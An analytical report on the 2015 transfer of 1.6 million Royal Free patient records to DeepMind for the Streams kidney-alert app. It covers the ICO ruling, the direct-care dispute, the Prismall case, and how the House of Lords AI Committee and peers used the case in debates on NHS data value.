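# The DeepMind–Royal Free case in UK debates on AI and health data policy

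## What happened between DeepMind and the Royal Free, and what did regulators find?

Under a 2015 arrangement, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust (the Trust) passed the records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company that Google had bought the year before. The Trust is a public body within the National Health Service that runs a group of London hospitals. DeepMind held the records for Streams, a smartphone app that warns doctors and nurses when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Nobody told the patients or asked for their consent. In July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the Trust had failed to comply with data protection law. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI warned that the case must not be repeated.

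### Streams and the 2015 agreement

The fullest account of the app, Streams, is in the High Court's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), a lawsuit that a patient later brought. It draws on evidence from Cían Hughes, a doctor who was central to building Streams. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood, so a rising level is a warning sign. Streams took in patients' test results and compared creatinine readings over time, using a decision tree that the NHS had published for all hospitals. If the readings met the criteria for an alert, the app sent one to a clinician's iPhone. The phone also showed the patient's earlier results and diagnoses, which staff had previously collected by hand from several hospital systems. The Trust was to have the app free for five years.

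Streams used no AI. Its decision tree is a fixed set of rules that DeepMind did not write. Some later accounts are unclear about this. For example, *Big Data and Public-Private Partnerships in Healthcare and Research* (Ballantyne and Stewart, 2019) describes DeepMind as planning to develop an algorithm from the NHS records. The documents provide some basis for the confusion. In October 2015 DeepMind asked an NHS research ethics committee to approve a study that would use machine learning to predict kidney injury, and the committee approved it two weeks later. DeepMind maintains that the wider project behind this application never went ahead, and that any patient data in it would have been anonymised or pseudonymised.

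The contract also covered more than the app. On 29 September 2015, Google UK Limited and the Trust signed an eight-page information sharing agreement for a platform then named Patient Rescue. The platform was meant to provide alerts for acute kidney injury, as well as real-time analytics, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), the academic lawyer Julia Powles and Hal Hodson, the journalist who had first reported the deal, pointed out that no term of the agreement ruled out AI or dealt with how to keep the records apart from Google's other data. DeepMind says it pursued only the kidney alerts and stored the data separately. In 2023 the patient's barrister did not contradict this, but he noted how little the company had disclosed about when it gave up the broader uses. As late as January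 2016, DeepMind and the Trust had signed a five-year memorandum, not legally binding, on plans for a much wider partnership.

The records identified patients. Each admission, transfer, discharge, test order and test result at the Trust's three hospitals generated an electronic message that could include the patient's name, date of birth, address and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's free-text notes. DeepMind received these messages, coded histories of diagnoses and procedures, and results for blood samples that GPs had sent to the Trust's laboratory. The agreement covered five years of past records, but according to Hughes the Trust sent four at most, because much of the older data was unusable.

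The sources differ slightly on when the data moved. According to Hughes's evidence, in October 2015 the Trust redirected to DeepMind a live feed that had served an earlier kidney project at University College London, and sent the historical records in one batch at the same time. Powles and Hodson say the flow began on 18 November. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, a law firm's summary of the ICO's ruling, gives that date as the day DeepMind began processing the records, which may explain the difference.

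DeepMind announced its work with the Trust on 24 February 2016 but did not mention the scale of the data transfer. The public learned the scale on 29 April from an investigation in *New Scientist*. Powles and Hodson put this at seven months after the agreement, five months after the data had moved and two months after the announcement. The Trust made clear only then that patients could opt out. Before the transfer, DeepMind and the Trust did not consult the ICO or the bodies that oversee health research and medical devices, and the only outside check was a self-assessment form on the security of DeepMind's systems.

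Trust in such schemes was already low because care.data, a government programme for sharing patients' data, had failed between 2013 and 2015. Powles and Hodson call that failure "profoundly damaging" and consider it inexcusable to have stayed silent towards patients after it.

### The argument over direct care

Two bodies of law applied to the transfer. The first was the Data Protection Act 1998, which placed primary responsibility on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A data processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The agreement named the Trust as controller and DeepMind as processor. Powles and Hodson doubted that DeepMind was only a processor, since it was structuring, storing and testing the data with expertise the Trust lacked. They thought it arguable that the company was a joint controller regardless of the contract. If the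 ICO had agreed, DeepMind would have had to answer for the transfer alongside the Trust. The ICO instead treated DeepMind as a processor acting on the Trust's instructions, as Suleyman and King (2017) noted on the company's behalf in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*.

The second was the common law duty of confidence. A hospital may share identifiable records if the patient consents, and NHS practice treats consent as implied when the sharing is for direct care, meaning the diagnosis, care and treatment of that individual. For example, a ward nurse can read a surgeon's notes without the patient signing a form. Uses that serve a wider population, such as research or planning services, need explicit consent or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. The Trust had neither for this transfer, so its position depended entirely on whether DeepMind's work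 counted as direct care.

Stephen Powis, the Trust's medical director, argued for this in the Royal Free Hospital's *Request for information* (2016), a letter to Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who was the independent adviser on the confidentiality of health data in England. Powis argued that Streams differed from tools that look for trends across a population because clinicians would use it at the bedside to treat particular patients. The NHS algorithm needs a year of past creatinine results, and a doctor assessing an alert will often want to look further back, for example for a previous kidney injury or a transplant. If the app lacked a patient's history when they arrived, the patient could suffer avoidable harm. Powis accepted that some data would always go unused, as in any hospital system.

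This argument is hard to apply to all 1.6 million patients, because most of them would never have a kidney injury. The Trust said that the condition affects more than one in six inpatients. From this, Powles and Hodson inferred that as many as five-sixths of patients had no direct care relationship with DeepMind, though they admitted that the fraction was very unclear. The data also included people who had left hospital for good, and some who had died. Powles and Hodson argued that if the mere possibility of a future illness were enough, DeepMind could hold the records of everyone in the NHS. They suggested that the app should fetch a patient's history only after the blood test that triggers the algorithm. Powis had told Caldicott that Streams could not work without its own separate store of data, but Powles and Hodson thought the Trust's systems ought to be able to handle such requests in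 real time.

The Trust had told Caldicott that Streams was still a prototype and that no clinician yet relied on it. In the National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter to the ICO that October, she reasoned that an app not yet in use for care could not justify a transfer for direct care. In December she told the Trust, in the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), that developing new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even where care is the eventual aim, and that implied consent holds only where the sharing fits what patients would reasonably expect. On this reasoning, the proportion of kidney patients hardly matters, because even a transfer confined to them could not have been justified as direct care while the app was on trial.

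She repeated the view in February 2017, and it became public in May when Sky News obtained the letter, as Digital Health reported in *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017). Her office had no statutory powers at the time, and she had agreed that the ICO would lead. In October 2016 she had told the ICO that she meant to suggest the Trust consider retrieving the data from DeepMind, but her December letter to the Trust did not include that suggestion.

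### The ICO's ruling of July 2017

The ICO found that the Trust had not complied with four of the Act's eight data protection principles: One, Three, Six and Seven.

Principle One requires fair and lawful processing. The ICO did not accept that the testing was direct care, so the Trust could not rely on implied consent, and it had not adequately informed patients. The ICO observed that someone who had gone to the emergency department in the past five years would not have expected a third party to have access to their record to test an app. Principle Three forbids excessive data, and the Trust had not shown that a test needed 1.6 million records. Principle Six protects patients' rights, including the right to object, which patients can hardly exercise if they do not know how their data is being used. Principle Seven covers security, including the contract between controller and processor.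 The ICO found the terms of the 2015 agreement too loose to ensure that DeepMind received only the minimum of data for a limited purpose, but it did not allege a leak or a hack.

The ICO separately criticised the timing of the Trust's privacy impact assessment, which examines a project's risks to the people whose data it uses. In a blog post published the same day, *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, it noted that the Trust had carried out the assessment only after DeepMind had patient data.

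The remedy was mild. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the press notice of the ruling, the regulator asked the Trust to sign an undertaking to do four things:

- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials;
- set out how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps on transparency;
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO.

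The undertaking was not a statutory sanction. The ICO had the power to issue fines of up to £500,000 but did not fine the Trust. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), doubted that it could have, because a fine required a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The four demands did not include deleting the records or ending Streams, and the blog post expressed confidence that the Trust could make the changes and continue its work.

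### The Trust's and DeepMind's side

DeepMind accepted part of the criticism at once. Suleyman and King wrote that the company had underestimated the rules around patient data and had been wrong not to publicise the work in 2015. They also wrote that it "got that wrong" when it treated Streams as a tool for clinicians, without making it accountable to patients and the public. They reported that nurses were saving up to two hours a day. By then the parties had replaced the 2015 agreement with a longer contract, which DeepMind published. Hughes later estimated that Streams had produced 52,000 alerts before the Trust stopped using it to detect kidney injury in about November 2019, but the number of alerts does not show how many patients fared better.

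DeepMind thinks the ICO got the facts of the testing wrong. Hughes's evidence is that developers built and first tested the app using invented patients. According to this evidence, the app was tested on real records only when Trust clinicians compared its results with their own findings, at intervals between December 2015 and December 2016. All the transferred records were in the system during those sessions, but the clinicians opened those of only 200 to 300 people. The High Court did not decide who was right. Even on DeepMind's account, it was storing the other records the Trust had handed over, so the dispute bears more on how far anyone intruded on patients' privacy than on whether the transfer had a legal basis.

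The Trust has been equally firm that it shared the data only for clinical safety testing. Its position led the *Medical Law Review* to publish a correction to Taylor and Wilson's *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Disclosure of Health Data* (2020), changing the purpose of the sharing from "development and testing" of the app to "what it maintained to be clinical safety testing". The distinction matters to the Trust because a hospital has to check any new system on live data before staff may rely on it, whereas developing a product for a company looks much less like care. Yet Powis's letter of July 2016 cited the safety rules but also described the tests as having "a focus on refining the design and functionality of the application". Caldicott relied on that description when she first objected, but Hughes later told the court that the tests had no such purpose.

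The audit, which the Trust commissioned from the law firm Linklaters, reopened the legal question. Its May 2018 report cleared the Trust of any breach of confidence, reasoning that a disclosure is acceptable if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. In a letter to the ICO that August, the National Data Guardian (2018) expressed "fundamental disagreement". She wrote that this reasoning relied on a case from before the Human Rights Act about anonymised data, and that more recent judgments start from what the patient would reasonably expect. She acknowledged that only a court could settle the point.

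### *Prismall v Google*

No court has tried the case. Andrew Prismall, a former patient of the Trust, first sued for breach of data protection law in 2021, but dropped the claim after the Supreme Court rejected a similar one against Google. In April 2022 he sued Google UK and DeepMind, but not the Trust, for misuse of private information. He claimed on behalf of all of the roughly 1.6 million patients and sought damages only for their loss of control over their records.

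English law allows one person to sue on behalf of a whole class if every member has "the same interest" in the claim. Prismall therefore had to set aside individual circumstances and base the claim on the least that had happened to any member. The judge, Mrs Justice Heather Williams, considered a hypothetical patient who had attended hospital once and had only a few innocuous details on file. In this scenario, the information was already public, and DeepMind had stored it securely for up to twelve months without anyone looking at it. She held that such a patient had no realistic prospect of establishing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than trivial damages. If Prismall relied on the facts of patients with more sensitive records, the class would no longer share the same interest. She struck out the claim in May 2023.

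The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on the same ground on 11 December 2024 (Morrison Foerster, *All Class, No Action*). The judges added that a representative claim for misuse of private information is "always going to be very difficult to bring" (quoted in Evans, 2024, *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*). Williams had expressly left open whether some patients might succeed if they sued on their own facts.

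## How did the House of Lords committee use the case?

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence used the case as a warning in *AI in the UK* (2018), its report on UK AI policy as a whole, published nine months after the ICO ruled against the Trust. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, had appointed the Committee in June 2017 to consider the "economic, ethical and social implications" of advances in AI. Such committees take evidence and make recommendations. By convention ministers reply, but they can reject the recommendations.

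The thirteen members worked for nine months under Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. He later put the evidence at about 225 written submissions and 22 oral sessions, according to Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament's debates. Members also visited DeepMind in September 2017. Their report, published on 16 April 2018, made 74 recommendations. UK Parliament's notice announcing it, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), emphasised ethics.

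Healthcare is the only sector with its own chapter. The Committee explains at the start of Chapter 7 that the issues AI raises in healthcare, such as the handling of personal data and the need for public trust, are representative of those it raises elsewhere. Its summary adds that AI had made impressive advances in medicine. Sobia Raza, a witness from a health policy think tank, repeated the point about representative issues in the PHG Foundation's *AI in healthcare* and noted that the Committee had also held an evidence session on health. The Committee therefore uses the NHS to represent AI in general, and within the chapter it uses one dispute at one hospital trust to represent much of the NHS.

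### The case in Chapter 7

The Committee discusses the case under the heading "The value of data". It introduces the case by pointing out that NHS trusts were making piecemeal arrangements with companies, some of which might have far more experienced negotiators. The ICO had instead considered whether the Trust had a legal basis for sharing the records and whether patients knew.

Box 8, which follows directly, is a short summary of the case whose only source is the ICO's press notice. The Committee writes that the Trust provided the data of around 1.6 million patients for a trial and failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, but does not explain what the Trust did wrong. The chapter omits the argument over direct care, on which the Trust based its whole defence. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, had rejected that defence and was one of the Committee's witnesses. The chapter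 quotes her on a broader failing: "What we have not done is take the public with us".

The Committee concedes in the box that Streams does not use AI or deep learning. It says it included the case because DeepMind's involvement highlighted problems in using patient data to develop technology, many of which are relevant to AI.

The Committee uses sharper language in paragraph 292, where it asks readers to bear in mind the lessons of the "Royal Free Hospital/DeepMind fiasco". The phrase came from one of its witnesses, medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records. The trade magazine National Health Executive also wrote of "last year's DeepMind fiasco" in its coverage of the report, and put the number of patients at almost two million.

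The Committee then quotes Doteveryone, a think tank concerned with the social effects of technology, which saw three major issues in the case:

- public bodies lack the competence to negotiate AI agreements with private companies;
- transfers of data can harm privacy rights and public trust;
- public bodies are giving valuable data to private companies for free.

The Committee does not test these charges, and the evidence for them is uneven. The charge about privacy and trust is the strongest, since the ICO had ruled that the Trust did not adequately inform patients. The charge about negotiators fits the ICO's criticism that the contract was too loose, but a loose contract does not prove that one side outwitted the other. DeepMind had also admitted that it underestimated the rules. Chapter 7 contains no evidence about how the two sides negotiated.

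The claim that the Trust gave its data away for free is hard to reconcile with the Committee's own account. Six paragraphs earlier, the Committee notes that DeepMind gave the Trust five years' free use of Streams in exchange for testing it. The Trust therefore received something in return, though arguably too little. The contract also made DeepMind only a data processor, so formally it did not acquire the records for its own purposes.

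Two witnesses gave evidence that the problem went beyond one hospital. Nicola Perrin, who led the Understanding Patient Data initiative at the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, confirmed that it was "absolutely the situation" that trusts were separately making different arrangements with different companies. The datasets varied widely in value and suitability. Julian Huppert called the system "very chaotic" and added that nobody had looked much at some providers whose standards were not very high. Huppert chaired the Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health, so he had some reason to direct attention to other companies. His point is still fair, because the publicity around DeepMind provides little information about suppliers that no journalist had investigated.

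The Committee concludes from this evidence, in paragraph 293, that inconsistent deals may stop the NHS from getting the full value of its data and may put intensely personal records in the hands of companies that cannot handle them securely. The second worry is reasonable, but the DeepMind case is a poor example of it because the ICO's criticism on security concerned the contract, not a leak or hack.

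### What the Committee recommended

In paragraph 300, the Committee writes, "There must be no repeat of the controversy", the line that later writers quote most readily. It argues that AI can spread through the NHS only if the public trusts the NHS to keep data safe, and that a second controversy would deprive the NHS of the benefits of AI and could stifle innovation.

The Committee's argument here is about consequences. It does not argue that a repeat would wrong patients even if it did AI no harm. It also offers little evidence for its forecast. Caldicott had warned that patients who do not know what is happening to their data may become "unwilling to share it with the people to whom they turn for care", but the chapter has no survey or opt-out figures to show that the DeepMind case had this effect. It also omits the collapse of care.data, which would have been a stronger precedent.

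In paragraph 301, the Committee suggests that NHS data could be "a unique source of value for the nation", and that the NHS should not share it lightly and should share it only in a way that lets the NHS recoup that value. Local deals between hospitals and AI developers threaten this because a trust may not realise what its data is worth. They also expose trusts to inadequate agreements, which is the point in the paragraph closest to the ICO's findings.

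The Committee's remedy, set out in paragraph 302, was a national framework for sharing NHS data, to be ready by the end of 2018. It wanted "NHS England (specifically NHS Digital)" and the National Data Guardian to write the framework, although NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national data systems, was then a separate body from NHS England. They would have support from the ICO, the Caldicott Guardians (the senior officials who protect confidentiality in each NHS organisation), and clinicians and trusts with experience of such deals. The Committee named the Royal Free as one of these trusts, although the ICO had found it in breach of the law only nine months earlier. Including it made some sense because it had direct experience of how an agreement could go wrong.

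The framework was to explain what a trust should consider when sharing patient data "in an appropriately anonymised form", what precautions to take, and how to account for the data's value and use. It was to give small companies, as well as large ones, access to the data. Patients were to know how the NHS used their data and be able to opt out.

The demand for openness and an opt-out directly addresses the case, because the Trust had told patients nothing before the transfer. But the reference to anonymised data does not, because the Trust had shared identifiable records and defended this as direct care. A framework limited to anonymised data would not have affected that defence.

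### Can one app stand for AI in the NHS?

The Committee's inference is sound for the parts of the case that don't depend on how the software works. A trust that shares records with a technology company must find a legal basis, limit the data, tell patients and write a precise contract, whether the company applies a fixed decision tree or trains a neural network. The Committee was right in Box 8, where it claimed only that many of the issues were relevant to AI.

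The legal argument changes, however, when a company trains a model. Streams was supposed to alert a clinician about a particular patient, so the Trust could at least argue that it was sharing records for that patient's care. A developer training a model may use the records of thousands of people who will never benefit from it. If developing technology is not direct care, as Caldicott reasoned, implied consent would be even harder to defend. But the developer may also have less need to know who the patients are, because a model can often learn from records without names, while an alert has to identify the patient.

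Doteveryone's complaint about giving away public assets applies better to a possible AI deal than to Streams. DeepMind did not write the rules in Streams, and patients' records did not improve those rules. But a company that trains a model on NHS records may end up with a product it can sell to hospitals anywhere.

The Committee had a closer example in DeepMind's work with Moorfields Eye Hospital on AI that interprets retinal scans, which DeepMind had told members about during their visit. The Committee mentions the hope that the project would shorten the wait for treatment, and later lists Moorfields beside the Royal Free as a trust with useful experience, but it does not compare the two agreements. A comparison might have shown how much of the trouble at the Royal Free came from the company and how much from the way the trust had handled the work.

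### The replies from government and campaigners

Ministers faced questions about the report on 24 April, eight days after its publication. The Labour peer Baroness Thornton raised the case as an example from her local hospital (Hansard, 2018). She thought it suggested that the NHS was inexperienced at procurement and negotiation, and that there was potential for "the Googles of this world to run rings round them". Like Doteveryone, she used a ruling on data protection as evidence of weak bargaining.

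Lord O'Shaughnessy, a health minister, replied that the case showed both the benefits and the risks of the technology. He said the government respected the judgments of the ICO and the National Data Guardian about "poor practice at the Royal Free", and that the hospital had responded well. He added that the General Data Protection Regulation, a stricter EU law, would take effect in a month, and that the government would write the National Data Guardian's ten data standards into every NHS contract. These measures concern how a trust protects records and do little to help it judge whether a company is offering it a good deal.

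Baroness Grender, a member of the Committee, then asked whether O'Shaughnessy accepted the deadline for a framework. He supported the idea and had already "kicked off" work on it in his department, but told her, "I cannot put a timing on that".

The government's formal reply arrived on 28 June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Ministers answered the recommendations in turn in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018). The table gives their answers on health data and one on public data in general that bears on the case. None of the answers includes a date for finishing the work.

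| Paragraph of the report | What the Committee wanted | What the government replied |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | ICO guidance to help public bodies value their data, and a power for the ICO to review significant data deals in advance | Knowing the commercial value could help in negotiations, but this needs more research; no answer on the power |
| 300 | No repeat of the controversy | It respects the judgment of the ICO and the National Data Guardian, and is working on a regulatory framework |
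| 301 | A way for the NHS to recoup the value of its data | The health department "has begun work" on policy |
| 302 | A data-sharing framework by the end of 2018 | Work by NHS England and NHS Digital is "ongoing" |
| 303 | Digital records in consistent formats by 2022 | A programme worth over £4 billion is under way, though its priorities are under review |

The department added, as "a point of clarity", that Streams did not use an AI algorithm, despite wide reporting that it did. It still agreed with the Committee that the lessons of the case applied to AI, and said they applied to other data-driven technology too. It also backed the National Data Guardian by name, but did not mention the Linklaters audit, which had cleared the Trust of any breach of confidence a month earlier.

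The government's answer on the framework is the least satisfactory. Ministers neither accepted nor refused the deadline. They described ongoing work to make NHS data available for research, which is only part of what the Committee had asked for. They answered the request for small companies to have access to data by listing funding schemes, and did not respond to the point about telling patients and letting them opt out. A member of the Committee, writing later for the charity Future Care Capital, called the government's promise to keep working with regulators on frameworks and codes "bland".

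The silence on paragraph 88 may matter more. The paragraph's proposed power to examine deals before public bodies sign them could have let the ICO review the eight-page 2015 agreement before any records were transferred. This recommendation fits the facts of the case more closely than any other in the report, but the Committee placed it in a chapter on data in general, far from Box 8.

The campaign group medConfidential, which had supplied the word "fiasco", criticised the report for a different reason. Its *Response to the House of Lords AI Select Committee Report*, issued the day the report was published, said that on the NHS the report "suggests nothing the NHS wasn't already doing anyway". The ministers' answers partly support this, since they described most of the work as already in progress. But the complaint is too sweeping, because the deadline was a new demand, and the one ministers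 avoided.

medConfidential also had a different remedy in mind. Its coordinator Sam Smith argued that public bodies must follow the law and that any tool sold to them must meet the same obligations. On this view, what the NHS needs is suppliers and hospitals that comply with existing law, and a better price for data would not put right an unlawful transfer.

### Google's takeover of DeepMind's health business

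The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. The week before, Google had absorbed DeepMind's health business, including the Streams team. Clement-Jones told the House that DeepMind was also winding up its independent review panel, which Huppert had chaired, and asked what this meant for the NHS, given the earlier trouble over its patients' data.

Lord Hollick, a Labour member of the Committee, put the most emphasis on the news. According to Hansard, he said that Google's purchase of DeepMind had brought in welcome money but had moved ultimate control to the United States, and that the reality of this control was now clear. He reminded peers that the business had benefited from a "controversial deal" with the Royal Free. He also recalled that Committee members visiting DeepMind had heard that Google had undertaken to keep the health business within DeepMind and in London. He asked the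 government what concerns it had about a transfer "in apparent contradiction to these undertakings".

The ICO had examined what a hospital did with its patients' records, but Hollick used the case to ask whether anyone could make a foreign owner keep its promises. He therefore argued that the ICO should have the resources to oversee the terms on which public bodies share data, and that the competition regulator should look closely at sales of AI companies to foreign buyers.

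His evidence for a broken promise was second-hand, since he was reporting what DeepMind had told members about an undertaking by Google. The legal change was also smaller than it sounded, because Google UK Limited had signed the original agreement with the Trust in 2015, and the Trust remained the data controller when the Streams team moved from one part of the group to another. The move did damage DeepMind's assurances of independence, because patients had been asked to trust a separate company with its own outside reviewers, and both the separation and the reviewers were now going.

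Other peers also raised the subject. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the Committee, asked for a response to the move. Lord Freyberg, an independent peer, cited the move as a reason to make the government's new code of conduct for health technology compulsory. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, speaking for Labour, said the problems with DeepMind and Google should "send shivers through all the work that is currently going on". By contrast, Lord Kakkar, a professor of surgery, praised DeepMind's eye-scan project with Moorfields, and asked how the government would help NHS institutions negotiate access to their data.

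Lord Henley, a business minister, replied that he could not answer every point, and he did not address the transfer to Google. He told Freyberg that the code was voluntary for now. He mentioned DeepMind only as one of the big names in AI that had made their home in Britain.

The case then faded from the Lords' general work on AI. The Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's select committees, published a follow-up report in December 2020. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020) summarises its main conclusions, which are that AI policy needs better coordination and that ethical principles need to be put into practice. The government's reply, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reproduces the recommendations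 on public understanding, ethics, jobs, regulation and the role of government. None of them mentions DeepMind, the Trust or the NHS. The closest is a call for the government to lead in "actively explaining how data is being used".

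## What did the case add to the argument over the value of NHS data?

The case became a well-known example for people who thought the NHS was letting technology companies have its data too cheaply, although no regulator or court had found that DeepMind underpaid the Trust. The ICO ruled on whether the Trust could lawfully share the records, not on their value. Peers and campaigners added the argument about price, which also drew on a wider worry that companies would train AI on NHS records and sell the results abroad.

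### What each side got from Streams

The Trust received five years' free use of Streams in return for testing it. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence learned this from Julian Huppert, but did not estimate what the app or the testing was worth.

In November 2016, when the Royal Free London trust announced the contract that replaced the 2015 agreement, it predicted that Streams would free over half a million hours of staff time a year, which it equated to more than 150 extra nurses. The two figures don't match well, because a full-time nurse works fewer than 2,000 hours a year, so half a million hours would amount to at least 250 nurses.

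The forecast also depended on a version of Streams that did not yet exist. DeepMind (2016) planned to spend five years extending it to cover sepsis and other causes of organ failure, and adding messaging and task management. The Trust stopped using the app to detect kidney injury in about November 2019, less than three years after the planned launch across its hospitals.

DeepMind's gain is also hard to price. It got a large hospital in which to test a product, and help from the clinicians there. In a written answer in December 2018, the health minister Lord O'Shaughnessy (2018) said the government was discussing safeguards with DeepMind and Google "as Streams grows into a global product". He added that the trusts would keep control of the patient data and that the companies could use it only for direct care. DeepMind could therefore hope to sell an app that the Trust had helped to test,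 but it had no right to build other products from the records.

### The Committee's evidence on payment

The Committee's witnesses mostly agreed that the NHS should get something back for its data, but disagreed about what form this should take. DeepMind accepted that "the NHS should be recompensed when it makes data available to companies" for developing AI, and added that there were many ways to return value.

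The Committee considered it reasonable for the NHS to ask, in return for its patients' data, for cheap or free use of any AI products that companies build from it. The only example it gave was Streams, so the Trust had already obtained the kind of return the Committee called fair.

Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and AI researcher, opposed any "monetary barrier to entry", arguing that developers must be able to fail at low cost. Martin Severs, medical director of NHS Digital, did not want a barrier either, but would have required developers to show a benefit to society as they used the data. He thought the public would see that as a fair deal.

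If companies can use NHS data for free, one whose product succeeds worldwide owes the NHS no more than one whose product fails. The computer scientist David Barber said a "golden share", through which companies return money to those who contributed the data, could address this. He said the Department for Transport already used one. If payment were due only once a product earned money, the scheme would also meet Harvey's concern about small developers. Under those terms, the Trust would have received money only if Streams had sold.

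### Why the quoted figures do not price NHS records

The Committee quoted three sums, all from Harvey's evidence. Two of them originated in a Royal Society report on machine learning, which put the direct value of public sector data at £1.8 billion and its wider social and economic benefits at £6.8 billion or more. These figures cover the whole public sector, of which health records are only a part, and they estimate the benefit of using the data rather than the price a buyer would pay for it.

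The third sum is the $1 billion that IBM paid for Merge Healthcare, an American company with the records of five to six million patients. Dividing the price by the number of patients gives roughly $170 to $200 each. At that rate, the records of the Royal Free's 1.6 million patients would have been worth around $300 million. But this calculation attributes the whole price to the records, when IBM also bought Merge's software, staff and customers. IBM also acquired the company outright, whereas DeepMind processed the records on the Trust's behalf and could not lawfully use them however it liked.

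Pricing NHS data is also difficult because the NHS may not own it. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, and the academic Mercedes Bunz reminded the Committee that organisations control data and do not necessarily own it. A hospital can decide, within the law, who processes its records and for what purpose, but that does not make the records goods it can sell, so a company pays for access to them.

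The value of that access also depends on who has prepared the data. The Committee explained that one person's record might be worth very little, a dataset more, and a dataset ready for training an algorithm more still. A company that prepares the data can reasonably claim part of the increase. Harvey called medical data "very chaotic at source". Much of the Royal Free's older data, for example, was unusable.

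### Patients' objections to sale and to profit

Public opinion limits both what the NHS can charge for data and what it can give away. Nicola Perrin told the Committee that people dislike the idea of the NHS selling data, and are even more concerned if companies profit at the expense of the NHS and patients. Charging companies a high price addresses the concern about profit but makes the objection to selling data worse.

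The ethicists Horn and Kerasidou (2020), in *Sharing whilst caring*, tried to satisfy both. They cite a 2016 study for the Wellcome Trust, in which many people drew a "red line" at sharing data with companies solely for private benefit. They explain this objection by arguing that people trust the NHS because everyone contributes to it and can use it, and that a partner working for its shareholders does not share that commitment. They think it would be unreasonable for the NHS to avoid companies, given how much the technology depends on them. They propose that the NHS require preferential access to the resulting products and allow the data to be used only to improve health. Companies would declare conflicts of interest and analyse the data under supervision where it is held, without taking a copy.

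Free use of Streams would meet the first of these conditions. The last would have ruled out the 2015 transfer, in which DeepMind received the records of every patient. Horn and Kerasidou are less reliable on the case itself. A single trust made the agreement, but they present it as part of the government's plan to extract value from NHS data. Google already owned DeepMind at the time, but they write that it bought the company afterwards.

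### Lord Mitchell's amendment

The argument over price reached Parliament before the Committee reported. In October 2017, three months after the ICO's ruling, Lord Mitchell, a technology entrepreneur for 40 years, raised the case in a debate on the Data Protection Bill. According to Hansard's *Data Protection Bill Debate* (2017), he did not know whether Google or the Royal Free had negotiated the better deal, but said "I know where my money would be". He wanted the NHS to license anonymised records and take a share of the profits.

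In January 2018 Mitchell moved an amendment that would have required the Information Commissioner to keep a register of "personal data of national significance", meaning data that public bodies controlled, that served the collective good, and that someone could make money from. The Commissioner would also have had to write a code of practice on sharing this data, with guidance on how to calculate value for money and secure a financial return. The amendment did not name the Royal Free, but Mitchell reminded peers of DeepMind when he introduced it.

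Lord Ashton, the minister, replied that somebody would first have to establish that the public sector was losing out. He also argued that data can return value in ways other than money, for example if a company's analysis leads to a cure. Mitchell insisted on a vote, and the Lords accepted the amendment.

The House of Commons removed the provision for a statutory code and a register. When the bill returned to the Lords on 14 May 2018, Ashton said that a statutory code would put public authorities in a "straitjacket" and that a register could guide cyberattackers to valuable data, according to Hansard's *Data Protection Bill* (2018). The ICO, whose ruling had made the DeepMind–Royal Free case famous, had also objected. It said that its job was to protect information rights and that it was not best placed to decide what data was worth.

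Mitchell then proposed that the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, should write the code instead. He again used the Royal Free as his example. According to Hansard, he said that the work had cost the hospital "next to nothing" and that its staff were "over the moon" but did not realise Google would sell DeepMind's algorithms all over the world. He withdrew the proposal after O'Shaughnessy promised in writing to involve him in the government's work on the subject.

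The case influenced Mitchell's campaign, but he described it inaccurately. He told peers in 2017 that the Trust had "sold its rights to its data", and in 2018 that DeepMind had bought access to anonymised records. The Trust had not sold its records, and those it shared with DeepMind identified patients. The algorithm he expected Google to sell was a decision tree the NHS had already published.

His fear was more realistic for Moorfields Eye Hospital, where DeepMind was training AI on about a million anonymised eye scans and would keep the resulting algorithms. By September 2018 he was using Moorfields as his example, saying it had entered a "barter agreement" without realising that the real value lay in the algorithms (Hansard's *NHS: Healthcare Data* (2018)).

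The argument did not depend on the case. Lord Clement-Jones said that Mitchell had taken considerable inspiration from a report by Future Care Capital. Think Digital Partners (2017) reported that Sir John Bell, an Oxford professor who wrote a life sciences strategy for the government in August 2017, had also warned of a company using NHS data to train algorithms and then "moving the algorithm to San Francisco and selling it". The case gave the price argument a familiar name and a large number of patients, but the stronger evidence for it came from other sources.

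### A fair return or the largest one

In the September debate, Mitchell complained that the government had gone from promising to "maximise" the value of data to seeking "fair" terms. He called "fair" a "soft, woolly word" that would benefit only large technology and drug companies. He proposed a sovereign health fund, modelled on Norway's oil fund, to collect the income from licensing NHS data and employ experts able to negotiate with global companies.

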